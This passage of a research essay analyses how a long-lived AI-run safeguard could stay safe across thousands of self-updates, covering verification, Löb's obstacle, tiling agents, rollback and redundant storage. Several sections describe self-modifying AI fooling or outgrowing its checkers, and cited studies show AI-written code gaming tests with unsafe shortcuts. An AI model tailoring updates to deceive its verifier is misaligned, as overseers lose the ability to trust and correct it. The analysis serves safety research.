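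A fixed safe region also limits how far the system can change. An endless series of small updates inside the region satisfies Scrivens's second condition, but the total change might stay small. In one experiment, 200 accepted steps improved the robot's performance by about 3% and brought it 95% of the way to the region's edge. A safeguard that has to replace its hardware or respond to a new kind of weapon would soon need to leave such a region.

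Scrivens deals with this by *ball chaining*. When the system nears the edge of the region, the verifier checks the current version again, measures its safety margin and draws a new region around it. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the verifier did this 42 times in 200 steps, and the system moved 234 times as far as one region would have allowed. Scrivens detected no safety violations among the accepted changes.

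But each new region depends on a new check, and any chance of error in those checks adds up over time, like the risk from the updates themselves. For the language model, Scrivens had to estimate L from samples and add a safety factor, whereas smaller networks had a proved value. The check also has to test for the right things. A stricter version with 50 prompts found 20 violations that the simpler one could not detect. Formal proof could make some of these checks much more reliable, but it would still require a correct description of what counts as safe.

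Scrivens also notes an exception to the theorem. If the miss rate falls more slowly than any of the power laws in the theorem but still has a finite sum, as 1/(n ln² n) does, the best classifier may meet both conditions. This matters more in theory than in practice because the limit for a fixed number of updates still applies. In Scrivens's example, that limit is about 9 accepted updates out of 100, 33 out of 10,000 and 87 out of a million. The total keeps growing, but a safeguard that needs thousands of repairs would take an extremely long time to get them.

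### The cost of checking a nearly perfect system

An approval rule can also stop progress because the remaining improvements are too small for it to confirm. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. An update may fix tasks the agent used to fail but break others it used to get right, so their first rule requires a large enough gain on the failed tasks and limits the average change on the others to δ.

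This rule assumes that the whole permitted change could be a loss. If Z is the agent's failure rate and E is the total allowance for measurement error, it can reliably approve an update only while the agent's average score is below

1 − (1 − Z)δ − E

With Z at 2%, δ at 0.02 and E at 0.01, the limit is about 97%. An agent that scores 98% could still improve, but this rule would never approve an update that improved it.

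Cai and colleagues get past this limit with a second rule, which measures how much the candidate loses on the tasks that the old version got right. If it loses nothing, even a small gain elsewhere can be enough. However, they prove that any rule needs more evaluations as the agent approaches a perfect score. Let u be the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score. In the worst case, reliably telling an update that closes half the gap from one that lowers the score by the same amount takes at least Z/(10u) evaluations on average. With Z fixed, this minimum doubles each time the gap halves. In a case they work out for the second rule, the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task both grow much faster, roughly with 1/u².

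Their experiment shows that a lack of evidence can hold back many good updates. Agents used three methods to produce 288 candidate updates for solving data-science programming problems. The approval rule, applied to 48 tasks at a time, approved only two. In later evaluations on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates from each method appeared to meet the target. One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 14.6 percentage points on failed tasks, but the lower end of the estimate was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points on the evaluation tasks.

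After a rejection like that, a coding agent performs somewhat worse than it could until somebody runs more tests. In a safeguard, the rejected update might have repaired a dangerous flaw, which would remain until the update was approved. The approval rule therefore has to account for both the risk of the new version and the risk of keeping the old one, and an urgent repair can deserve approval on weaker evidence than an optional improvement would need.

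## Proving that each update is safe

Tests can miss a flaw if its trigger is too rare to appear in any of them. A proof can rule out such a flaw because it covers every situation its assumptions describe, including those nobody thought to simulate. Proof also changes how errors add up over a long series of updates.

### Shared doubt and fresh doubt

A doubt is *shared* if it concerns something that every update relies on, such as the axioms from which all the proofs start. If the axioms are true, they are true for update 5,000 as well as for the first. A doubt is *fresh* if each update brings a new, independent chance of error. With a shared doubt of s and a fresh doubt of r per update, and counting every error as fatal, the cumulative failure probability after n updates is

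1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r)^n

| Shared doubt | Fresh doubt per update | 5,000 updates | 500,000 updates | 5 million updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.6% | 39% | 99.3% |
| none | 0.1% | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A 0.1% doubt is ruinous if it arises anew with each update, because the risk compounds. Proof is valuable to a safeguard because it can replace these separate doubts with a single doubt shared by all the updates, and a shared doubt of 0.1% is a minor worry. The founders would then be making a claim about something like the probability of perfection, but for a method of approving programs instead of a single program.

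### A machine that waits for a proof

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which needs a proof before every rewrite of its own code. As described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), it starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function (a formula for scoring success).

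The searcher goes through possible rewrites, each paired with a proof, until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher itself. Leaving the program alone includes continuing to search, so the machine does not make a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would give higher utility. Only six instructions can change a proof, and none of them can insert a theorem that does not follow from the axioms.

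If the utility function measured only average success, the machine could approve a rewrite with a rare but disastrous flaw, as the test by Wu and colleagues could. Schmidhuber notes that the function could prioritise worst-case performance instead.

The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. A safeguard built this way might reject a repair it needs. Most later designs called Gödel machines avoid this problem by giving up proof. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) lists the Darwin, Huxley and Red Queen Gödel machines, which rely on measured or learned improvement, and the Red Queen machine also changes its verifier along the way. These designs are more practical, but every approval is again a judgement that could be wrong, so each update adds a new chance of error.

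### Why an AI cannot simply trust its successor

Yudkowsky's goal of a billion safe self-modifications leaves very little room for error in each one. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein says that a risk below 1 in 100 billion per modification would be enough for a 99% chance of success. Experiments can't establish a risk that low, because the AI will have to stay safe after it becomes far more capable than anything its makers can simulate. The only way Fallenstein knew to be that confident about untested situations was a formal proof checked by a computer.

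The difficulty arises when an AI and its successor use the same proof system. Call the system T, and suppose that it is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The AI would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes will be safe.

The second step fails because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can already prove. So if T could prove the second step for all statements, it could prove all of them, including that 0 = 1 and that a disastrous action is safe.

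Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then A is true." Suppose T can prove that A is true if T proves A. It can then go through these steps:

1. If T proves L, T can also prove that it has done so, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together with L, this gives a proof of A.
2. So if T proves L, then T proves A, and by the supposition A is true.
3. That is exactly what L asserts, so T has now proved L.
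4. From steps 2 and 3, A is true.

An AI could avoid the second step of its own argument by checking each of its successor's actions in advance. But a successor is useful partly because it can work out things that its predecessor could not. An AI enforcing the weapon ban in year 2 cannot check decisions that its successors will make in year 4,000 about materials that nobody has discovered yet. Limiting an AI's memory and speed does not avoid the problem either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with those limits.

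### Partial ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to add an axiom to T stating that T's proofs are reliable. This gives a stronger system that can prove T's proofs are reliable but still can't prove that its own are. An AI could start with 5,000 such layers and give its successor 4,999. Any finite number of layers eventually runs out, so this does not work for a safeguard meant to last forever. It could be enough for a fixed period, because the founders can count the updates and start with more layers than they need. Each successor would be able to prove slightly less than the one before, although a safeguard may never need the lost theorems.

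Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's draft paper on "tiling" agents offers two technical solutions to keep trust from running out. An agent tiles if it will approve successors that share its goals and way of deciding, which then repeat from one agent to the next like tiles in a pattern.

One solution uses an endless series of proof systems, each of which trusts the next subject to a condition. Each system can check the condition for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers. In the worked example, the condition is that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The solution avoids Löb's theorem, but an AI that used it would believe that set theory contains a contradiction.

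In the other solution, the proof system includes a number k whose value it can't determine. An AI can trust its successor as long as k is above zero, and each handover lowers k by one. Mathematicians working outside the system can show that k may be as large as they like. But it is unclear what k would mean to an AI that had to rely on it.

Both solutions apply to agents that reason by strict logic in a known environment. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* acknowledges that this is very far from how a realistic AI would work. The draft leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

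*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that question. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. The main result is that an agent that makes its decisions one at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it does not know what its later decisions will be.

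The results rest on strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force further self-modifications, whereas replacing a safeguard's AI model could change almost every response. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

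A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge that value. The error doesn't grow as it passes through the proof, and its average over time tends to zero as the agent learns. But this is weaker than the finite-sum condition for bounded risk. An agent that made a serious error at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would meet it, yet would make 70 errors in the first 5,000 steps and never stop making them. The follow-up also requires the agent to explore in order to guarantee the best possible behaviour. That could be disastrous for a safeguard, because exploring might mean stopping laboratory inspections to see what happens.

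A more basic limit of tiling results for a safeguard is that they only address whether an agent would want to change itself. An agent that doesn't want to change itself can still install a flawed update by mistake.

### Is ordinary program verification enough?

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued on LessWrong that Löb's theorem was a strange place to begin. People predict their own behaviour without running into the theorem, and software engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method can settle such questions for every program.

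Steinhardt pointed out that an AI chooses which modifications to make, so it can choose ones that are easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that might occur. A computer can always check such a list. More generally, the AI could require a proof of safety for every modification. This would rule out some modifications that are safe but impossible to prove safe, but that did not seem like a serious restriction to Steinhardt.

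Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started by requiring a proof for each modification, and that the lost modifications were not the problem. Steinhardt was confident in the scheme because a modification with a proof of safety really is safe. The AI needs to reason the same way about its successor, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so.

In Fallenstein's view, the first AI has to rely on a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors, which do the same in turn. Detailed analysis of the program would not be enough, because the first AI can't examine the millionth. AI number 999,999, which is much smarter than the first, will have built the millionth on principles that neither the first AI nor its makers understand.

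Steinhardt still wanted a concrete example of a system that would run into this obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models, since nobody could write down a real self-improving AI. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't necessarily run into the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning could ever be reliable enough for a billion modifications.

The difficulty of proving a safeguard's updates safe depends largely on whether the proof checker ever changes. Suppose the founders fix a proof system and a specification, and a separate checker examines every update against them. The founders have to trust the proof system once, from outside, and no version of the AI has to prove it reliable. Steinhardt's approach could then be enough, if the specification describes something engineers can prove. Fallenstein's problem returns if an update replaces the proof system,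 or if the specification has to cover what later versions will do with abilities nobody can yet describe.

### What a fixed checker cannot do

A checker that never approves a bad update must reject some good ones. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this for any automatic checker that always reaches a decision, if there is no limit on what the proposed programs may do. They construct a program that runs the checker on itself, then behaves badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Letting the checker make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

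A strict checker can work despite this result by rejecting every update that lacks a proof. The construction is still a warning, because an AI that writes its own updates could learn how the checker works and tailor its proposals to it.

A checker can make perfect decisions if it has a finite list of proposals and judges each by its behaviour over a limited time, but the decisions are perfect only for the score it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true score. In the weapon ban, each update might have a correct proof and find more of the workshops that the specification describes, but find fewer of the kinds that it leaves out.

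### Bugs in verified software

A proof about software can be correct and still fail to protect anyone. The specification or the description of the hardware and the outside world may be wrong. The proof checker may have a bug, or the failure may come from code that nobody verified.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

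Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are a similar case. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs, found by feeding compilers randomly generated programs. CompCert, whose main translation steps had been proved correct, was the only compiler whose latest version produced no wrong code in the tests, after about six years of processor time. Earlier versions of CompCert did have errors, which were in a part without a proof and in an incomplete description of the processor.

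Proof checkers are usually small, but they change too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof assistant, and explains that changes to its code can easily break assumptions that older parts rely on. Few of these bugs would accidentally affect a proof written in good faith, but an AI that searches hard for any proof the checker will accept is more likely to find such a bug.

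The amount of unverified code should shrink as AI improves. In MIRI's interview, Luke Muehlhauser objected that formal verification takes too much human labour to cover a large system. Fallenstein expected future AIs to prove theorems about all their own components, although for something like image recognition the theorem might only be that it always finishes in time. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. They did not have to decide whether the specifications were right, and getting better at proofs helps least with that problem.

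### Which doubts return

If a safeguard kept the same axioms, checker and specification for 10,000 years, all its updates would share any doubts about them. But each new type of chip would need a new description, and each new sensor would need code to connect it, so changes of equipment would raise new doubts. Maintainers could limit these by designing new chips to run the old instructions. The old proofs about the software would then still apply, and only the chip would need a new proof.

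A chip can malfunction even if its description is perfect. Fallenstein gives the example of a cosmic ray hitting a transistor, and suggests proving how the program behaves on ideal hardware, then using error correction to make it very likely that the real machine behaves the same way. Some risk of new malfunctions remains for as long as the machine runs, including between updates.

The specification is harder to protect because it has to be revised as the threats change. If each revision has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal mistake, revising once a century gives about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake in 10,000 years. Revising once a decade raises the chance to 63%, and revising with every update raises it to 99.3%, the same as with no proofs and a q of 1 in 1,000. To keep the total chance to 0.5% with one revision a century, each revision could have only a 1 in 20,000 chance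 of a fatal mistake.

If someone discovered how to make the banned weapon from other materials, engineers would need to revise the specification. They could prove that the new version still forbids everything the old one did, which would prevent the revision from weakening the ban unnoticed. The proof would not show that the new rules describe the new materials correctly, because that depends on chemistry.

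The same requirement would eventually block necessary updates, because some old rules become impossible to follow. If the specification requires inspectors to check customs records in a format that no longer exists, maintainers have to remove or replace that rule. They couldn't do so if every update needed a proof that nothing had been removed.

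## Rolling back a bad update

Tests and proofs will let an occasional dangerous update through. The safeguard can still survive if somebody notices the problem in time and restores an earlier version, but rollback depends on equipment that the same update may have damaged.

### The steps of a rollback

Many phones can already roll back a bad update. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that the phone has two storage areas and installs the new version in one while running the old version from the other. After a restart, a program checks the new version's files for corruption. If the check finishes, the phone marks the new version as good, according to the project's *update_verifier*. If the new version repeatedly fails to start, the phone's start-up program should mark it as unusable and return to the old one.

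A safeguard would go through similar steps, and each depends on something that must still work after the update.

| Step | What has to keep working |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version | Storage, and hardware that can still run the old version |
| Watch the new version | Sensors and records that the update cannot alter |
| Detect a problem | A standard of correct behaviour that does not come from the updated part |
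| Restore the old version | Power, a route for the command, and a loader that the update has not damaged |
| Confirm that it works | Tests of the restored version under present conditions |

A bad update is easy to detect when it stops a phone from starting, but a flaw in the weapon ban could be very hard to notice. If inspectors overlooked one kind of workshop, their reports would look the same as if there were none to find. A check for corrupted files would also miss a badly written program that had been copied perfectly.

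### How much rollback helps

Suppose a flawed update is already running. Let m be the rate per year at which the flaw causes final failure, d the rate at which the operators detect it, and s the probability that restoration then succeeds. If both rates are constant, final failure comes before detection with probability m/(m + d). Otherwise the operators detect the flaw first, and restoration fails with probability 1 − s. The chance that a flawed update ends the protection is therefore

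m/(m + d) + (1 − s) × d/(m + d)

Without verification or rollback, the safeguard in the running example has a 99.3% chance of failing within 10,000 years. Suppose that a flaw takes 100 years on average to cause final failure (m = 0.01), that the operators take one year on average to detect it (d = 1), and that 99.9% of restorations succeed (s = 0.999). A flawed update then has a 1.1% chance of ending the protection. About 1 percentage point of that comes from flaws that cause final failure before the operators detect them, and 0.1 points come from failed restorations. The failure chance per update, q, falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 92,000, and the cumulative failure probability falls to 5.3%.

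Slow detection removes most of this benefit.

| Average time to detect a flaw | Flawed updates that end the protection | Failure within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| 1 month | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 years | 9.2% | 37% |
| 30 years | 23% | 69% |
| 100 years | 50% | 92% |

Bugs in the Linux kernel last 2.1 years on average, and flaws that lasted that long would give a risk of about 10%. A few hard-to-find flaws can contribute more risk than all the others combined. If nine in ten flaws take a year to detect on average and the tenth takes a century, the risk is 26%, and the hard-to-find flaws account for more than four-fifths of it.

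The ratio of d to m matters most. With the values above, a flaw is 100 times as likely to be discovered harmlessly as to cause final failure. That assumption may be reasonable for accidents, but if weapon-makers had found the flaw, the first sign of it might be a finished weapon.

### When the update damages the way back

On 19 November 1982, when the Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for more than six years, its controllers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent it a new charging routine because its batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the routine overwrote the data that kept the lander's main antenna pointing at Earth. One of the two radio receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so the lander needed the antenna to receive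 a correction as well as to send data.

The controllers detected the problem quickly, declaring an emergency the next day and soon working out what the routine had overwritten. They calculated where the antenna would now be pointing, turned up the transmitter and sent commands for the next four months, but the lander never responded. They could not be sure why, since a battery switch might also have cut off the computer.

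Repeated attempts help only if they can fail for different reasons. Three independent restoration methods that each work 90% of the time would together give an s of 0.999. Viking's controllers tried far more than three times, but every attempt relied on the same lander receiving a signal through the same antenna.

In January 1982, as a precaution against the failure of the last receiver, they had installed a routine that would make the lander transmit on its own if it received nothing for about two months. The routine still needed a correctly pointed antenna. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen for such a transmission on 5 May 1983, but the mission never resumed.

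Voyager 2 survived a similar mistake in July 2023, when a series of commands turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe automatically resets its orientation several times a year, and JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) forecast that the next reset would restore contact in October. Controllers restored contact sooner, on 4 August, by sending a very strong signal from Australia. Both methods could work because the mistaken commands had disabled neither the automatic reset nor the probe's ability to receive a strong signal.

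CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 blocked its own correction in another way. The company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, so machines that came online after that were safe, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But the update had already sent machines into an endless cycle of restarts. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. A machine stuck in that cycle may never run long enough to download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to test rollback and to release such updates in stages.

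A flaw in the emergency system can also have no effect until an emergency. In June 2006, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), controllers tried to correct a trivial mismatch between an orbiter's two control systems but wrote the data to the wrong memory addresses. The error removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the direction the antenna would point in an emergency.

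The flaw went unnoticed for five months. Then a routine command drove a panel against its stop, and the orbiter's software wrongly registered a jam in the panel's mechanism. It turned the orbiter to an emergency position that exposed a battery to the sun. The software wrongly classified the hot battery as overcharged and stopped charging it too early, while the antenna pointed away from Earth. Both batteries were probably flat within 12 hours.

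The model uses the same s for every flaw, but these updates damaged the things needed to reverse them. If 1% of flawed updates also make restoration impossible, the 10,000-year risk in the example almost doubles, from 5.3% to 10%. The best defence is a restore mechanism that ordinary updates cannot change. It will still need repairs, and operators should not make them at the same time as other updates.

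### Testing the restore mechanism

A restore mechanism that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose it breaks about once in 1,000 years. If the operators test it every two years and repair any fault they find, it is out of order 0.1% of the time, which matches the s of 0.999 in the example. If they test it once a century, it is out of order 4.8% of the time, and the 10,000-year risk rises to 25%.

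Practising restorations on the live safeguard would be a mistake. If every restoration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing final failure, even when nothing was wrong beforehand, then practising every two years has a 99.3% chance of ending the protection within 10,000 years. Operators would need to practise on separate equipment similar enough to the real safeguard to reveal the same faults.

False alarms carry the same risk. One false alarm every ten years would cause 1,000 unnecessary restorations and, on the same assumption, a 63% chance of final failure. A very sensitive detector could therefore do more harm than a slower one that is usually right. The operators can reduce this danger by confirming an alarm before they act on it, but a real flaw could cause final failure while they do.

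### Flaws older than the saved versions

Once an update introduces a flaw, later versions usually inherit it. Operators who find the flaw after 20 years may have to go back ten versions, so they need to have kept a copy that old.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied this problem in long computer calculations, which save their progress at intervals. If an error corrupts the data unnoticed, every later save may contain it. Applied to a safeguard that is updated every T years and keeps its k latest versions, including the current one, their estimate of the chance that no clean version is left when the operators detect the flaw is

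e^(−d(k − 1)T)

If the safeguard updates every two years and a bad update is detected after one year on average, keeping five versions brings this chance down to 0.03%. If detection takes 20 years on average, the safeguard needs to keep 71 versions to bring it below 0.1%.

Storing all 5,000 versions would probably be cheap, but the operators would also need to know which one to restore. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a method for recovering calculations that goes back to older saves when the latest is corrupt, which may take several tries. A failed try only delays a calculation, but a safeguard's operators might restore a version and learn decades later that it had the same flaw.

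Aupy and colleagues also consider checking each state just before saving it. If the check never misses an error, the latest save is always good. But a check that reliable would have caught the flawed update in the first place.

The restored version may also contain the same flaw, not yet triggered. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch in inputs behind the July crash had been in the software since February. The first detection rules with the extra input accepted any value for it, so the software did not try to read it until the 19 July rule checked its value.

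Withdrawing the rule stopped further crashes but left the mismatch in the installed software. CrowdStrike scheduled the software fix for August. If a safeguard's operators saw the symptoms disappear after a rollback, they might wrongly conclude that the restored version was sound.

### When the old version no longer fits

In November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data because a memory chip failed. The probe could still receive commands, and Universe Today describes how engineers prompted one of its computers to send back a copy of its memory, about 3% of which was corrupt. They knew what the lost program should contain but could not put it back where it had been, and no other free space was large enough to hold it.

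The engineers divided the program into sections, stored these in different places and corrected every reference to the old location. They sent the first part on 18 April 2024. A signal takes about 22.5 hours each way, so they learned two days later that the repair had worked, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024). The repair succeeded because the command link still worked and people could adapt a decades-old program to damaged hardware. But it took five months, and a weapon ban might not survive that long without readable inspection reports.

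Changes outside the safeguard can make an old version dangerous even if it runs perfectly. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI models repeatedly rewrote programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. One shortcut was to remember the last answer and check again only if the user's access token had changed. This passed every test until the experimenters introduced permissions that could be withdrawn higher up without changing the token. The programs with the shortcut then kept acting on permissions that had been withdrawn.

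A system that chose programs by their old test scores kept running an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, even though it had a correct one in storage every time. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores under the new rules, the system chose a program that passed the main tests in all 48 runs, but separate tests found unsafe behaviour in three of those runs.

In another comparison, the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests, but the current program kept running because a rule retained it in such cases. Zhang and colleagues propose restoring a version only if it passes today's tests, and pausing if none does. Pausing is safe for a program that grants permissions, but in the weapon ban it would stop inspections, so the operators might have to choose the least dangerous of several bad versions.

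Slow detection makes this choice harder. Suppose each later update has a 5% chance of being essential, perhaps because it covers a new way of making the weapon. A version from one update ago then has a 95% chance of still being adequate, but one from ten updates ago has only about a 60% chance. The alternative is to remove the flaw from the current version, which keeps the useful changes, but this fix is another update and may also be flawed.

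### What restoring the program leaves behind

A rollback can undo only what somebody has recorded. If an update raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, for example, nobody can work out the old value from the new one. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an AI changed the tools, settings and other software around an AI agent in 600 tasks. The change improved the agent in 478 of them, but in 197 of those, the accompanying undo procedure did not reliably restore the earlier state.

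Most of these failures were avoidable. The simplest set of undo operations could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes, but a larger set that also covered files and network connections could reverse 191. A change counted as reversible only if the agent could return to its earlier state from a range of starting conditions, which is harder than undoing the change once on the machine where it was made.

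The flaw may also have spread to other systems. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback is complete only if it also deals with everything derived from the bad version, such as stored data and other AI agents that inherited it. A flawed version of the weapon ban might have marked hundreds of laboratories as safe. Those records would still mislead the restored version unless somebody found and corrected them.

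Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that rollback restores a system's configuration but cannot undo some of its actions in the outside world. If a bad update published instructions for making the weapon, restoring the old program would not make people forget them. The safeguard therefore needs a check or a delay before it takes irreversible actions.

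### Why some risk always remains

Rollback multiplies q by the chance that a flawed update ends the protection, which is above zero unless m is zero and s is exactly 1. Faster detection cannot bring this chance below 1 − s, because some restorations still fail. If the chance stays constant and flawed updates keep arriving at a steady rate, the cumulative failure probability still approaches 100%.

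Combining rollback with verification that misses 1 flaw in 1,000 gives a q of about 1 in 92 million. The cumulative probability of failure is then 0.005% over 10,000 years, 0.5% over a million years and 42% over 100 million years.

These figures assume that flaws that pass verification are as easy to detect later as any others. They are probably harder to detect, because flaws triggered too rarely to show up in tests will also rarely show up for the people watching the new version. If those flaws take a century to detect on average, and m is still 0.01, rollback only halves the risk left after verification, from 0.5% to 0.25% over 10,000 years.

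## Spare copies and error-correcting storage

A rollback needs an intact copy of the old version. Keeping one for thousands of years is among the easier problems in running a safeguard, because its operators can store several copies and repair damaged ones from those still intact. They could also run spare copies of the whole safeguard, ready to take over when one fails. But spares don't help if something disables them all at once, as a bad update could.

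### How to keep data exact

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and occasionally a bit flips by accident. The simplest protection is to store every bit three times, compare the copies regularly, and reset any copy that disagrees to the majority value. An error then lasts only if two of the three copies flip between comparisons. With more copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially. Finnveden and colleagues add that modern error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than repetition. They conclude that a specification could almost certainly survive for millions or even billions of years without an error.

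A reader objected in an online comment that any fixed amount of repetition will probably fail to protect the data over a long enough period, and asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The reply, which Finnveden and colleagues link to, assumes a daily majority vote and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, a rate for ordinary computer memory. The table gives the reply's results for a billion years and the same calculation for 10,000 years.

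| Copies of each bit | A petabyte after 10,000 years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 billion errors | 99.6% of bits have flipped |
| 3 | about 20 errors | about 2 million errors |
| 5 | 1 in a billion chance of any error | 1 in 10,000 chance of any error |

Fires and earthquakes destroy whole machines, so the reply's scheme also keeps a complete set of the data at each of five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its set, and operators replace a lost set within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one set always survives over a billion years. The whole scheme stores 25 petabytes for each petabyte it protects. Storing all data this way would heavily burden an institution with rivals, but only a few crucial files, such as the constitution behind the weapon ban, would need it.

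The reader was right in principle, because a fixed number of copies leaves a constant chance of failure and so cannot meet the finite-sum condition. But a billion years is 100,000 times as long as the running example.

### Hidden damage and shared damage

The calculation assumes that somebody checks every bit every day and that errors are independent. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, model what happens otherwise. With two copies on disk, the data disappear if the second copy fails before anyone has found and repaired the damage to the first. If most faults are latent, the average time until this happens is about

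αM²/(D + R)

where M is the average time before a copy develops a latent fault, D is the average time to detect it and R the time to repair it. The factor α is 1 if faults are independent, and smaller if one fault tends to bring on another.

In the paper's example, M is about 32 years. If nobody checks the copies, the data last about 32 years on average, so the second copy adds almost nothing. Checking three times a year raises the average to 6,129 years. If α is 0.1, so that a second fault arrives ten times as soon after the first, that average drops to 613 years. By the same formula, daily checks would leave a 1.4% chance of losing the data within 10,000 years if faults are independent, and 13% if α is 0.1.

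Baker and colleagues think α could be as low as 2 in a million. The value of α matters even more with many copies. For disks that fail visibly once in 160 years and take 20 minutes to repair, each extra copy multiplies the average lifetime by about 4 million if failures are independent, but by only ten if α is 2 in a million.

Copies can fail together for mundane reasons. When the attacks of September 2001 destroyed a New York data centre, its work moved to a backup site across the river, as planned. But the staff could not get there through the chaos, and eventually the backup stopped too. Encrypting every copy with the same key creates a similar weakness, because losing the key makes all the copies unreadable.

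David Rosenthal, one of Baker's co-authors, doubts that anyone can know whether a storage system is good enough. *Keeping Bits Safe* considers how to give a petabyte an even chance of surviving a century undamaged. If random flips were the only danger, each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. To test that, engineers would have to fill 1,000 such systems, wait a year and look for about five flips. At the physics laboratory CERN, about one byte in 800 million became permanently corrupt within six months, at least a billion times the rate that half-life would allow.

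However, a daily vote among five copies could cope with either CERN's error rate or the higher one in the billion-year calculation if the errors were independent. Rosenthal's stronger objection is that real failures are correlated and that the software for comparing and repairing copies has its own bugs. No affordable test could rule out such problems for a century, let alone 10,000 years.

### What exact storage leaves unprotected

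A perfectly preserved text is useless if nothing can read it. Baker and colleagues describe photographs stored in a camera maker's proprietary format, which become unreadable once the company stops supporting that format, even though every bit is intact. A safeguard could avoid this by keeping the old programs and building new machines that can run them.

Preserving the text's meaning is harder. An AI understands most goals in terms of other concepts it has learned, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that if those concepts shift, it is unclear what happens to the goals. Suppose the weapon ban's constitution requires inspecting every laboratory. After 5,000 years, every letter might still be correct, but the AI applying it might no longer count an automated workshop as a laboratory.

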